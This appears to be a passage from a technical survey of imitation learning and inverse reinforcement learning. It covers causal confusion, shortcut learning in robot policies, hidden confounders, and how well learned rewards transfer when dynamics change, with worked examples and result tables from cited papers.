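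This shows that a different algorithm can remove the failure, but the new algorithm also had access to the environment and its returns, which imitation learning normally lacks. It was difficult to get the same information from statistics on the demonstrations. In the MountainCar recordings, the previous action shared 0.65 bits of information with the expert's current action, compared with 0.38 and 0.71 bits for the two true causes. A standard test for causes measures how much information each variable adds once the previous state and action are known. All three variables added less than 0.03 bits, because the current state of a deterministic simulator follows from the previous state and action, so the test would have rejected the true causes too.

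GAIL, which also acts in the environment, did about equally well on Hopper with and without the previous action in its input, though it needed about 1,500 episodes. But acting in the environment does not always protect a policy, since Qi and colleagues saw GAIL fail on Hopper when they added a nuisance variable.

### Two policies that fit the same demonstrations

The brake light isn't a perfect predictor, because the few frames in which braking starts or stops contradict it. Some features have no such exceptions. Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *CIVIL*, describe a robot that learns to pick up a coffee cup in a kitchen where the cup always stands next to a bowl. Let c be the cup's position along the counter, and let b be the position of the spot 10 centimeters to the right of the bowl. If the cup stands on that spot in every demonstration, b = c throughout, and the policies

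π₁(c, b) = c and π₂(c, b) = b

reach for the same place in every recorded frame. If someone then moves the bowl 30 centimeters to the left, π₁ still finds the cup and π₂ misses it by 30 centimeters.

Every policy π(c, b) = w₁c + w₂b with w₁ + w₂ = 1 also fits the data, but misses by 30w₂ centimeters. Dai and colleagues give the general version for linear policies. Let each row of a matrix X be one recorded observation, and let W be the weights that produce the expert's actions XW. If the features are perfectly correlated, there is a nonzero V with XV = 0, so W + V produces the same actions on all the data. Once the correlation breaks, multiplying the new observations by V no longer gives zero, so W and W + V produce different actions. With high-dimensional images, adding frames removes some of this freedom in the weights, but the part that comes from a perfect correlation remains even after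 a million frames if they all come from the same kitchen.

### Which of the good fits training returns

The algorithm determines which member of the family it returns. Suppose it uses gradient descent on the squared error and starts with both weights at zero. Since b and c are always equal, both weights receive the same updates and end at 1/2, so the robot misses by 15 centimeters.

Now suppose the network represents the bowl's position on a scale s times as large as the cup's, perhaps because the bowl takes up more of the image. Gradient descent then gives the bowl s²/(1 + s²) of the influence on the action, so the robot misses by 27 centimeters when s = 3 and by 3 centimeters when s = 1/3. If training instead finds the perfect fit with the smallest sum of absolute weights, the policy uses only the feature on the larger scale. The robot then misses by 30 centimeters when s = 3 and doesn't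 miss when s = 1/3.

The environment and the demonstrations are the same in all these cases, so only the algorithm and the network can explain the difference between 0 and 30 centimeters. But no way of choosing among the policies that fit the demonstrations is right for every teacher. Another teacher might have wanted the robot to reach for the spot beside the bowl and would have recorded exactly the same demonstrations, so an algorithm that succeeds with one teacher must fail with the other.

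The missing information has to come from another source, and Dai and colleagues ask the teacher for it. Before the demonstrations, the teacher sticks small printed markers on the objects that matter. While demonstrating, the teacher can also say what to attend to ("pick up the cup"). In a coffee-making task, users attached the markers in less than 15 seconds. Training then ties part of the network's internal representation to the marker positions and hides image regions that the teacher did not point out, so the trained robot needs neither markers nor spoken hints.

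### The reply from feedback

Spencer and colleagues think causality is the wrong diagnosis for the experiments with the previous action. De Haan and colleagues treat the previous state and action as a confounder, a common cause of the current observation and the expert's current action. But both are in the data. When every relevant variable is observed, the expert's response to an observation is the same whether the observation arose naturally or an experimenter set it:

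P(a | do(s)) = P(a | s)

Cloning finds the right policy without causal reasoning if it has unlimited data covering all the relevant situations and a policy class that contains the expert's policy. On this account, the failures come from too little data or too narrow a policy class, and feedback makes them worse. A learner that brakes by mistake receives "braking" as its previous action at the next step, so it brakes again. The learner makes few errors, but they are concentrated in the states that its own behavior makes common.

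The table gives the name and error bound of each of the three regimes. H and μ mean the same as in DAgger's bound, ε is the error rate on the expert's states, and B is the largest ratio, over all states, of how often the learner visits a state to how often the expert does.

| Regime | Expert's policy in the class | B is finite | Cloning's extra cost is at most | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
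| Easy | yes | not needed | near zero, as ε falls to zero | more data |
| Goldilocks | no | yes | the smaller of BμHε and H²ε | a simulator |
| Hard | no | no | H²ε | an expert on call |

ALICE, a family of algorithms proposed for the middle regime, runs the learner in a simulator without querying the expert again. One version estimates how much more often the learner visits each recorded state than the expert did, and weights the training loss accordingly. For example, an expert driver brakes at once for a pedestrian, so few recorded frames show a pedestrian ahead with the brake light off. A learner that never brakes is in that state much more often, so ALICE would give those frames much more weight. If the estimated ratios are accurate, the gap between the learner's performance and the expert's falls to order Hε.

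Spencer and colleagues also trained cloned policies with and without the previous action on 25 demonstrations per task, using 20 million optimization steps for the simulated robots. Adding the previous action made almost no difference on MountainCar (a return of −105.4 with it and −107.8 without) or HalfCheetah (4338 and 4388). It may have done some harm on Walker2d, where the average return fell from 5349 to 4451, and on Ant, a four-legged robot, where it fell from 3353 to 2919, but the results varied widely. These results support the claim that stronger optimization can make the previous action fairly harmless. Only MountainCar was among the five tasks of the original experiments, so this isn't a full replication.

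### What more data and larger networks would change

The two accounts lead to different predictions for different kinds of feature. For the brake light, more data should help. A thousand frames of a driver starting to brake are much stronger evidence against relying on the light than ten are, and a network large enough to recognize pedestrians can fit them. A network that is too small will fit the common frames better and keep getting these rare ones wrong, however much data it gets. In the experiments of de Haan and colleagues, some policies caught up when given more demonstrations, which partly fits this prediction. The others may have needed more data, a better network, or both.

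In the bowl example, neither more data from the same kitchen nor a larger network can help, because the cup and the bowl never vary separately in the demonstrations. A larger network may only add more ways to fit them. Feedback doesn't explain this failure either, since someone other than the robot moved the bowl, and the robot would miss the cup on its first attempt. Spencer and colleagues' consistency argument doesn't apply here, because it assumes data in which the cup and the bowl sometimes vary separately.

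### Demonstrations from several environments

Collecting demonstrations in environments where a spurious feature behaves differently can separate it from the cause of the expert's action without running the policy. Suppose the expert's action equals c, and a spurious variable n equals c in one training environment and 2c in another. A linear policy w₁c + w₂n fits both only if w₁ + w₂ = 1 and w₁ + 2w₂ = 1, which forces w₂ = 0. Ordinary cloning on the combined data would then find the right policy without any change to the learning algorithm.

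For a flexible network it isn't. The policy

π(c, n) = c + k(n − c)(n − 2c)

also fits both environments perfectly, for any value of k. In a new environment where n = −c, its action is wrong by 6kc². Two environments rule out every wrong linear policy here but leave infinitely many wrong nonlinear ones, so the algorithm still has to choose.

*Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies* (Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2023) builds a preference for invariance into the training loss. The method, ICIL, splits each observation into a part that all environments share and a noise part specific to each one. Training adjusts the shared part until a classifier can't identify the environment from it, and the policy receives only that part. Further terms in the loss keep the two parts independent, make them predict the next observation, and discourage actions that lead away from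 states the expert visited. ICIL needs demonstrations from at least two environments that differ in their noise variables. It assumes that the expert's actions depend only on the shared part and that no hidden variable influences them.

An experiment with ICIL in CartPole, where a cart has to balance a pole, added three noise variables, each a copy of a real state variable. The copies were multiplied by 1 in one training environment, by 2 in the other, and by random factors between −1 and 1 in the test. Further runs used 6, 9 and 12 noise variables, with five demonstrations from each training environment. As the number of noise variables grew, ICIL kept performing well, while cloning and a method that also models the expert's states got considerably worse. The calculation with the bowl suggests why. In a single environment, gradient descent splits influence equally between a variable and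 its exact copies, so one copy gets half and four copies together get 80%.

The other test used hospital records, and the action was a doctor's decision to put a patient on a ventilator. Bica and colleagues added 20 noise variables that matched the decision 10% of the time in one training set, 20% in the other and 80% in the test set. A policy can reverse a yes-or-no variable that matches only 10% of the time and so predict the decision correctly 90% of the time. ICIL agreed with the doctors in 85.5% of the test cases, compared with 78.3% for cloning.

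All the methods had data from the same environments, so this difference comes from the algorithm and the representation it learns. Adding a penalty for differences between environments was not enough. Cloning with invariant risk minimization, which adds such a penalty, reached 79.1%, and it generally did not help on the control tasks. On CartPole, removing the term that hides the environment from the classifier reduced performance the most. The hospital test measures only agreement with recorded decisions, so it can't show whether a policy would keep performing well when its own decisions affected the patients.

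### When the distracting objects disappear

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, ran a similar test on a simulated two-armed robot, in which one arm picks up a red cube and passes it to the other. Six other cubes, with fixed colors and positions, lay on the table in all the training demonstrations. The cloned policy, an Action Chunking Transformer (ACT) that worked from camera images, completed 89% of the transfers with the six cubes present and 23% without them, although removing them makes the task no harder.

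Chen and colleagues then changed the training data and the algorithm separately. They recorded demonstrations with varying numbers, positions and colors of extra cubes. They also trained Causal-ACT, an adaptation of de Haan and colleagues' method that switches off random image features during training, then uses rewards from trial runs to choose which features to keep.

| Training | Transfers completed with no extra cubes |
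| --- | --- |
| ACT, six fixed cubes | 23% |
| ACT, six cubes with varying positions and colors | 34% |
| ACT, one to six varying cubes, each number equally likely | 91% |
| Causal-ACT, six fixed cubes, random choice of features | 48% |
| Causal-ACT, six fixed cubes, features chosen by reward | 82% |

By the interventionist definition, the training environment and the algorithm both cause the failure here, since changing either one removes most of it. Varying the number of cubes worked even though no demonstration had an empty table, but varying only their positions and colors did little.

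Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to spurious correlations between the extra cubes and the task, but cubes that never change, except when an arm hides one from the camera, can hardly correlate with anything. A constant feature can still do damage, because a linear policy can get part of the fixed offset it needs from a weight on "cubes present". That weight causes no error until someone removes the cubes. The failure is then another case where the data don't determine the policy, not one where a feature predicts the expert's action.

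It is also unclear how much of Causal-ACT's success comes from finding causes. Even a random choice of features doubled ACT's success rate, so training with missing features seems to help by itself. The search has 153,600 image features to choose from, so it can test only a tiny share of the combinations.

### Shortcuts in generalist robot policies

Generalist robot policies act on camera images and a written instruction, and they learn from demonstrations collected in many laboratories. The largest open collection, Open X-Embodiment, has over a million episodes. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) used a simulator that imitates two parts of this collection to test three policies trained on it. All three were told to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one part, but they consistently went to pick up a Coke can, a task found only in the other.

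The structure of the collection invites this. Each laboratory records a few tasks in a few scenes, so the background reveals which laboratory it is and therefore which tasks are likely. Xing and colleagues measure the link with a score from 0 to 1. For two equally large collections that share no object positions and no camera viewpoints, the score is

4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the variety of positions and viewpoints inside the two collections, measured as entropy in bits. With one position and one viewpoint in each, C = 0 and the score is 1. With four equally likely positions and four viewpoints in each, C = 8 and the score is 1/3. Variety weakens the link only in relative terms, however. The viewpoint still reveals with certainty which collection an image comes from, and only overlap between the collections can change that.

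Xing and colleagues used simulated tasks from LIBERO to test when policies rely on the camera's viewpoint. Half of the training data combined one range of viewpoints with one set of object positions, and the other half combined different viewpoints with different positions. The test paired each half's viewpoints with the other half's positions. Policies relied completely on the viewpoint and never succeeded when there was little variety within each half or the two halves' viewpoints were far apart. More variety or a smaller distance led to some successes in all three types of policy, including π₀, which had already trained on large robot data sets. But when the researchers raised the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 by giving each task its own, one policy's success rate in the swapped test fell to zero, because every viewpoint now identified a task.

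In a real-robot experiment, π₀ was trained further on demonstrations with one object filmed from camera A and another filmed from camera B. When the cameras were swapped, it succeeded 20% of the time and often did the task paired with that camera in training rather than the one it was instructed to do. Adding demonstrations with an unrelated third object, filmed from both cameras, raised success to 75% and eliminated the wrong-task behavior. Adding computer-generated images of each scene from the other camera's position, instead of the third-object demonstrations, raised success to 55%.

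The result with the third object is surprising because the new demonstrations don't contradict the shortcut. A policy that follows the instruction for the third object, and otherwise relies on the camera view, still fits all the data. But π₀ learned to follow the instruction, probably because following it everywhere had become the simpler rule. The data caused the improvement, but only in combination with an algorithm and a network that tend to learn simple rules.

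Xing and colleagues suspect that the same tendency explains why the shortcuts are visual. In Open X-Embodiment, the laboratories' images differ much more than their instructions do, and training picks up features with large differences first. This is the effect of the scale s in the bowl example. They did not test whether other losses or architectures would resist the shortcuts, so their experiments provide much more evidence about the data than about the algorithm.

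### When the expert saw something the learner cannot

All these remedies assume that the learner observes whatever the expert's choice depended on. Suppose a person guides a robot's gripper and can feel whether a box is light or heavy. The person uses 10 newtons for light boxes and 30 for heavy ones, half the boxes are heavy, and both kinds look the same to the camera. A policy trained to imitate these demonstrations with a squared loss will apply 20 newtons, which is wrong for every box.

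If the observation also includes the previous force, a policy that repeats that force makes no errors on the demonstrations after the first step, because the expert's previous force reveals the weight. When the robot acts by itself, the first force is a guess, and the policy repeats it until the end. More demonstrations of the same kind only reinforce the rule. Spencer and colleagues concede that hidden confounders of this sort hurt cloning even with unlimited data. With DAgger, the policy would learn from the expert's labels that the robot's own previous force carries no information about the weight, but it would then fall back to 20 newtons unless something visible, such as a slipping box, revealed the weight.

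Causal imitation learning uses a diagram of the causal links between variables to decide which ones the policy can safely use as inputs. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) tested it in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The expert knows the robot's heading, while the learner instead gets a compass reading that depends on both the heading and an unobserved wind. In a simplified version, if the wind always turns the compass by 20 degrees during the demonstrations, the learner can subtract 20 degrees to get the right heading. If the wind later turns it 20 degrees the other way, the learner's heading is off by 40 degrees. The diagram shows that the compass affects neither the expert's actions nor the outcome, and a graphical test excludes it from the policy's inputs.

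They ran four algorithms with and without the misleading sensor. Besides cloning and GAIL, they used SQIL, which gives the learner a reward of 1 for the expert's steps and 0 for its own, and IQ-Learn, which learns action values that imply a reward. They also tested a simulated humanoid with hidden tremors and a misleading vibration sensor. The table shows how often each policy reached the goal after the distribution of wind or tremors changed.

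| Policy | Four-legged, medium maze | Four-legged, large maze | Humanoid, medium maze |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert | 87.6% | 55.9% | 33.8% |
| Cloning, sensor excluded | 77.9% | 39.8% | 10.4% |
| GAIL, sensor excluded | 74.1% | 7.3% | 0% |
| SQIL, sensor excluded | 90.7% | 45.0% | 24.7% |
| IQ-Learn, sensor excluded | 84.3% | 58.9% | 19.1% |
| All four, sensor included | 0% | 0% | 0% to 5.4% |

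On the four-legged robot, changing the loss did not help policies that received the compass, while removing the compass improved all four algorithms to some degree. The decisive factor was therefore the inputs, which fall under the policy class among the four candidate causes. How well a policy did without the compass still depended strongly on the algorithm. Cloning reached 89% of the expert's success rate in the medium maze and 71% in the large one, where it gradually drifted off the expert's path because removing a spurious feature does not stop small errors from growing.

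Tagor and colleagues also compared returns for GAIL, SQIL and IQ-Learn during training, while the wind or tremors still had their original distribution. The versions with and without the sensor did about equally well, and in some cases the sensor seemed to help. Tests in the original conditions therefore cannot reveal this problem, even when the policy chooses its own actions.

The method requires the causal diagram, and it doesn't recover what the expert saw. It worked in the mazes because the robot's position, joint angles and velocities carried enough information to steer without the exact heading. When no safe set of inputs exists, the graphical test can show that imitation is impossible, as it should for a gripper that can't sense weight. Tagor and colleagues also assume that hidden influences link only nearby time steps, which makes the calculation feasible over a thousand steps. A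 gust of wind can satisfy that assumption, but a heavy load carried for the whole episode would violate it by linking every step to every other.

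## What a learned reward loses when the environment changes

Inverse reinforcement learning may avoid these failures, because an agent can retrain on the inferred reward after the dynamics change. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives the example of learning a reward from one car in one city and using it to train a different car in another city. Whether this works depends on which reward the algorithm returns, because many rewards explain the same driving.

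### Why many rewards fit

Ng and Russell, who formally introduced the IRL problem in 2000, already acknowledged this ambiguity, as Skalse and Abate (2024) recount in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Part of it comes from reward shaping. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward r by

r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

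where γ is the discount factor, a number no larger than 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step the agent has to wait for it. Along any path, the added terms cancel. The step into a state adds γ times its Φ, and the step out of it subtracts Φ one step later, when the discount supplies another factor of γ. If Φ is zero wherever an episode ends, only −Φ of the starting state remains. The policy can't change where it starts, so shaping shifts the return of every policy by the same amount and the best policy stays the best.

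The rest of the ambiguity depends on how the expert behaves. A perfectly optimal expert shows only which actions are best. Many IRL methods instead assume an expert who acts somewhat randomly but takes better actions more often, so the action frequencies show how much better one action is than another. For two standard models of such an expert, Skalse and Abate prove that rewards producing the same behavior can differ only by shaping and by what they call S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward.

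This ambiguity reduces robustness only when the dynamics or the discount factor changes. While both stay the same, all the rewards that fit such an expert rank all policies in the same order, so training on any of them favors the same policies. If the expert is instead perfectly optimal and shows every optimal action, the rewards that fit have at least the same optimal policies.

### Two destinations

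Suppose an agent in state s can take action a, which leads to x, or action b, which leads to y. It receives a reward of 1 at x or 0 at y, with no discounting, and then the episode ends. The expert takes a. Let the potential Φ be −5 at y and 0 everywhere else. The shaped reward is then 0 for taking a, −5 for taking b, 1 at x and 5 at y. An IRL algorithm could return this reward because it explains the expert's choice as well as the true reward does.

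Then someone swaps the destinations, so that a leads to y and b leads to x.

| Action | Total under the true reward | Total under the shaped reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a, before the swap | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| b, before the swap | 0 | −5 + 5 = 0 |
| a, after the swap | 0 | 0 + 5 = 5 |
| b, after the swap | 1 | −5 + 1 = −4 |

After the swap, b is the right action, but an agent that trains on the shaped reward still takes a, because the shaped reward is 5 for a and −4 for b. A cloned policy would make the same mistake without the extra training.

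The learned reward attaches the −5 to the action b, although it belongs to the move from s to y. If the −5 applied to whichever action led to y, a would total 0 after the swap and b would total 1, which is correct. But action a never led to y during the demonstrations, so they contain no evidence about what the reward for that move should be. A reward that depends only on the state avoids this problem because it cannot attach the −5 to an action. The expert's choice then shows only that x is worth more than y, which is all the agent needs to know to choose b after the swap.

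### A reward on states only

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built this restriction into a method called AIRL. Like GAIL, it trains a discriminator and a policy against each other. GAIL's discriminator is useless as a reward after training, because it outputs 0.5 for everything once the learner matches the expert. AIRL gives the discriminator a fixed form from which a reward can be read off:

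D(s, a, s′) = exp(f(s, a, s′)) / (exp(f(s, a, s′)) + π(a | s))

The policy trains on the reward log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a | s), where f is a learned function and π(a | s) is the probability the current policy gives to the action. So f acts as the reward, and the −log π(a | s) term encourages some randomness.

When the learner matches the expert, D is 1/2 everywhere, so f must equal the logarithm of the expert's action probability. This reward works in the training environment, but it scores each action by how often the expert took it there. Ignoring randomness, such a reward in the two-destination example would be 0 for a, −1 for b, and 0 at both x and y, so a would still have the higher total reward after the swap.

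Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The terms with h have the form of shaping, so they can capture the shaping in the learned reward, and the agent uses g as its reward in the new environment. If the dynamics are deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, then at the optimum g equals the true reward plus a constant, and h equals the value of each state, which is the total reward the best policy can expect from that state onward.

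Restricting g to states is not enough in every environment. On a board where every move goes from a white square to a black one or back, adding 1 to the reward of every white square and subtracting 1 from every black one does not change the best behavior, because the changes cancel every two steps. Demonstrations on this board therefore cannot reveal them. But if the agent can later stay put, it can collect an extra 1 per step by standing on a white square.

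To exclude such cases, Fu and colleagues require decomposability, which means that every state must be linked to every other. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. On the board, white squares are linked only to other white squares. If the agent could already stay put during training, a white square could lead to itself or to a black one, and the whole board would be linked.

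### How far the rewards transferred

In the first test, Fu and colleagues generated small random environments with 16 states and 4 actions. When the learned reward could depend only on the state, AIRL recovered the true reward, and the policy trained on it was optimal under new dynamics. When the reward could also depend on the action, the policy trained on it under the new dynamics was only slightly better than random.

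The next test used a small maze in which the agent had to go around the left side of a wall during training and the right side during testing. State-only AIRL was the only method that consistently reached the goal, because the other learned rewards favored the old path, which was now blocked. Finally, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned from demonstrations to run forward, and the experimenters then shrank and disabled its two front legs. With the state-only reward, it learned to turn and crawl with its hind legs.

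| Method | Score with two legs disabled |
| --- | --- |
| Training on the true reward | 315.5 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | 130.3 |
| GAN-GCL, state-only reward | −43.4 |
| GAN-GCL, reward on states and actions | −44.8 |
| GAIL policy, used without retraining | −58.8 |

The gap between AIRL and GAIL overstates the benefit of learning a reward, because the AIRL agent trained on the damaged ant and the GAIL policy did not. GAN-GCL, an earlier adversarial method that scores whole episodes, also trained on the damaged ant, but it had already done badly on the undamaged one. The fairest comparison is with a version of AIRL whose reward could depend on the action as well as the state. It too trained on the damaged ant but failed to move it forward at all, so restricting the reward to states seems to explain the difference.

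However, restricting the reward to states can lower performance. On HalfCheetah, with nothing changed between training and test, state-only AIRL scored 892, compared with 1840 for the unrestricted version. A reward that depends only on states can't, for example, penalize large motor commands.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that transfer also depends on the algorithm that trains the policy inside AIRL. They compared PPO, which maximizes the reward alone, with SAC, which adds a bonus for random behavior. SAC imitated the expert better and faster in the original environment. But if the expert maximizes reward alone, the state-only reward that AIRL recovers with SAC contains the extra term

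γα · E[log π(a′ | s′)]

where α is the weight of the bonus and the average runs over the expert's next step. This term measures how predictable the expert will be one step later, which depends on the old dynamics.

The experiments covered five transfers: three between mazes, one to an ant with disabled legs, and one to an ant with legs twice as long. When AIRL used PPO to learn the reward and SAC to train a new policy on it, the results came close to training on the true reward in all five. Rewards learned with SAC transferred badly, whichever algorithm trained the new policy. Since the environments and the form of the reward stayed the same, this loss comes from the training procedure. The results also show that better imitation in the original environment can accompany worse transfer.

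Zhang, Liu and colleagues also replace decomposability with a condition on the matrix P of transition probabilities under the expert's policy. They require P − I, where I is the identity matrix, to have rank |S| − 1, the highest possible for |S| states. A follow-up, *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), argues that environments with many states satisfy this condition almost automatically.

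But neither condition is sufficient when the dynamics are random. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe a two-state world that satisfies both conditions, in which the next state is state 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the agent does. Because actions have no effect, an expert who wants to be in state 1 behaves exactly like one who wants to avoid it, so a state-only reward with the wrong sign fits the expert's behavior perfectly.

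### Any change of dynamics can defeat the guarantee

Skalse and Abate ask what an IRL algorithm can guarantee without assuming that the reward depends only on the state. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, according to how differently the rewards rank policies. If the new dynamics differ from the old ones at all, even in a single state, then whatever the expert did, the rewards that fit the demonstrations include two at distance 1 from each other under the new dynamics. The result covers optimal experts and both standard models of experts with some randomness.

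Their example is a grid with a slippery floor. An agent that tries to move right goes straight right, up and right, or down and right, each with probability 1/3, and the other directions work the same way. One reward pays 1 for any step to the right, straight or diagonal, and −1 for any step to the left. Another pays −1 for a straight step right and 2 for a diagonal one, with the signs reversed for steps to the left. On the slippery floor, both pay an average of 1 for trying to go right, −1 for trying to go left and 0 for trying to go up or down. When the floor dries and the agent always goes straight, the best direction is right under the first reward and left under the second.

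A much smaller change than drying the floor can do the same damage if the rewards are large enough. Suppose a robot's movement succeeds with probability 0.99 and slips with probability 0.01, and is worth 1 more than standing still. Adding 100 for success and −9,900 for a slip leaves the average reward unchanged, so the demonstrations can't rule out these additions. If the probability of a slip rises to 0.011, the additions average −10, and the robot will prefer to stand still. An even smaller change has the same effect if the additions are correspondingly larger.

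A change of discount factor is just as dangerous, unless actions never affect where the agent goes. In Skalse and Abate's three-state example, the agent can go to its destination directly or through an intermediate state. Let Φ be 1,000 at the intermediate state and 0 elsewhere. With a discount factor of 0.9, shaping adds 900 when the agent enters that state and subtracts 1,000 one step later, which is discounted to 900, so the two cancel. If the same reward is used with a discount factor of 0.91, the subtraction is discounted to 910 and the detour looks worse by 10.

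### Bounds that grow with the change

Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. Their learner receives a record of how often an expert visited each state, but the expert acted under slightly different dynamics. The learner then looks for a policy that visits the states equally often under its own dynamics and is otherwise as random as possible. They compare its return with that of a learner whose expert acted under the learner's own dynamics. The difference is at most

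γ · R · d / (1 − γ)²

where R is the largest size of the true reward. The distance d adds up the differences between the old and new probabilities of each next state, for the state and action where this sum is largest.

If a change moves half a percent of probability from one destination to another, d is 0.01. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the learner loses at most 0.9 out of a possible return of 10. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 99 out of a possible 100, so it guarantees almost nothing. Viano and colleagues show that the bound can't be improved in general.

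The two results are compatible because they concern different learners. Viano and colleagues' learner fits its reward while matching the expert's visits under the new dynamics, instead of reusing a reward from another environment. It therefore avoids the errors that a reward with a hidden −9,900 can cause after a change. The bound requires that some policy can match those visits, which isn't always possible when the dynamics differ. R is the size of the true reward, which the task determines, whereas Skalse and Abate put no limit on the rewards that might fit.

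Limiting the size of the reward also helps a learner that does take its reward to the new environment. If no reward in the slipping example could be larger than 10 in size, raising the probability of a slip from 0.01 to 0.011 could change the movement's average by at most 0.02. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a general version, for experts who keep some randomness. A policy trained on the learned reward in the new environment falls short of the best one by at most

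(2/η) · max{2ε/σ, D² sin²θ}

where ε measures how far the expert is from optimal under the learned reward, and η and σ are constants of the problem. D is the largest distance between two rewards that the algorithm may return. The angle θ compares the shaping terms possible under the old and new dynamics, and is small when the dynamics are similar.

If D has a limit, a small enough change does little harm beyond the error of the original fit. Without a limit, the bound guarantees nothing, which agrees with Skalse and Abate's result. Their measure also ignores scale, so two rewards can be at distance 1 even when it matters very little which one is optimized. The two results are therefore compatible. Demonstrations alone don't guarantee transfer even to nearly identical dynamics, but an algorithm that allows only moderate rewards gets a guarantee for small changes.

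### Planning for the worst reward that fits

Most IRL methods pick one of the rewards that fit the demonstrations, more or less arbitrarily, and treat it as the true one. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose keeping the whole set. For each policy, the designer finds the reward in the set under which that policy falls furthest short of the best one, then chooses the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest.

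In the two-destination example, let φ be the value of the shaping function at y, and suppose every φ from −5 to 5 gives a candidate reward. After the swap, b is better than a by 2φ + 1. Always choosing a could therefore lose 11 (if φ = 5), and always choosing b could lose 9 (if φ = −5). The safest policy chooses b with probability 0.55, which limits the expected loss to 4.95 in either case. This is hardly better than tossing a coin, but the designer learns that the demonstrations don't determine which action is better. Lazzati and Metelli call this smallest worst-case loss the "uninformativeness" of the data for the task. If the designer knows that the reward depends only on the state, b is better under every remaining candidate, and the uninformativeness falls to zero.

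The proposal limits the damage from a bad choice among the rewards but adds no information about which one is true. It is still far from use on robots. Whether the optimization can be solved efficiently depends on the kind of data and the task, and the paper's algorithm, Rob-ReL, only estimates how strongly the expert would prefer one given policy to another.

### Spurious features in a learned reward

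A learned reward can also depend on the wrong features, much as a cloned policy can learn to brake when the brake light is on. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) adapts that example to a reward for braking while the light is on. Optimizing this reward could make the mistake worse, because the agent can brake once to turn the light on, then collect the reward for as long as it keeps braking.

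*Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (2024) shows that pooling demonstrations from different experts into one data set under the same label can cause the learned reward to pick up spurious correlations.

*Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) describes a further weakness of adversarial methods. Early in training, the discriminator can distinguish the expert from the learner by whether the robot has lifted the block. As the learner improves, that difference disappears, but others remain, such as the brightness of the images or the starting positions of other objects. If the expert's images are brighter, a discriminator that relies on brightness gives the learner the same low reward whatever the arm does. The policy then gets no useful signal and becomes worse.

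In one experiment, simulated robot arms learned tasks from camera images, with 100 human demonstrations per task. A GAIL agent could lift a block from an otherwise empty table but failed when two more blocks lay nearby, while a policy trained by behavioral cloning did about equally well in both cases. The extra blocks alone therefore can't explain the failure.

The TRAIL method trains the discriminator to unlearn any difference that lets it distinguish expert from learner in frames irrelevant to the task, such as the first frames of each episode. It also cuts the learner's episodes short, so that successful behavior stays rare in the learner's data and the discriminator can keep using it to recognize the expert. TRAIL reached the expert's level on all four main tasks, none of which had a deliberately added spurious feature. GAIL with the shorter episodes but without the training on irrelevant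 frames did worse on all four and failed completely at inserting a block.

In *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023) instead applied invariant risk minimization to the discriminator. This is the penalty for differences between environments that barely helped cloning in the hospital test. They assumed that the training data come from different settings, such as several experts or older versions of the policy. The table shows average returns for GAIL with SAC and 10 expert demonstrations. The smoothing penalty is an ordinary way to keep a discriminator from becoming overconfident.

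| Task | Expert | GAIL | With smoothing penalty | With invariance penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant | 4304 | 2163 | 3292 | 4291 |
| HalfCheetah | 9019 | 942 | 1983 | 2353 |
| Hopper | 1710 | 3080 | 2819 | 3316 |
| Walker2d | 3985 | 3129 | 3076 | 3705 |

The invariance penalty gave the best average in all four tasks and nearly matched the expert on Ant. But the smoothing penalty, which isn't designed to find invariant features, achieved about half of that improvement, so removing spurious features may explain only part of it. The results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 1835 for plain GAIL on Ant. In a simple navigation task, the invariance penalty helped in some settings and hurt in others. The results support the claim that spurious features slow imitation down, but Ovinnikov and Buhmann trained and tested in the same environment, so the results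 don't show how well the learned reward would transfer.

### When the demonstrations lack the information

Experts with different goals can produce the same demonstrations, as the two teachers in the bowl example do. When this happens, only new data or a correct assumption can help identify an expert's goal.

Restricting the reward to states is an assumption of this kind. It worked for the disabled ant because a reward on states can express the goal of moving forward. But suppose the expert in the two-destination example took action a only because the button for action b was painful to press. This expert would still take action a after the swap, while an agent with a state-only reward would press the painful button.

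Recording the expert under a second set of dynamics can replace the assumption. In the original example, if the expert takes b after the swap, φ cannot be −5, because an expert with that reward would take a. If the expert is perfectly optimal, choosing b shows only that 2φ + 1 is positive, so φ could be anything above −0.5. If the expert's action frequencies show how much better b is, then 2φ + 1 must equal 1, so φ must be 0.

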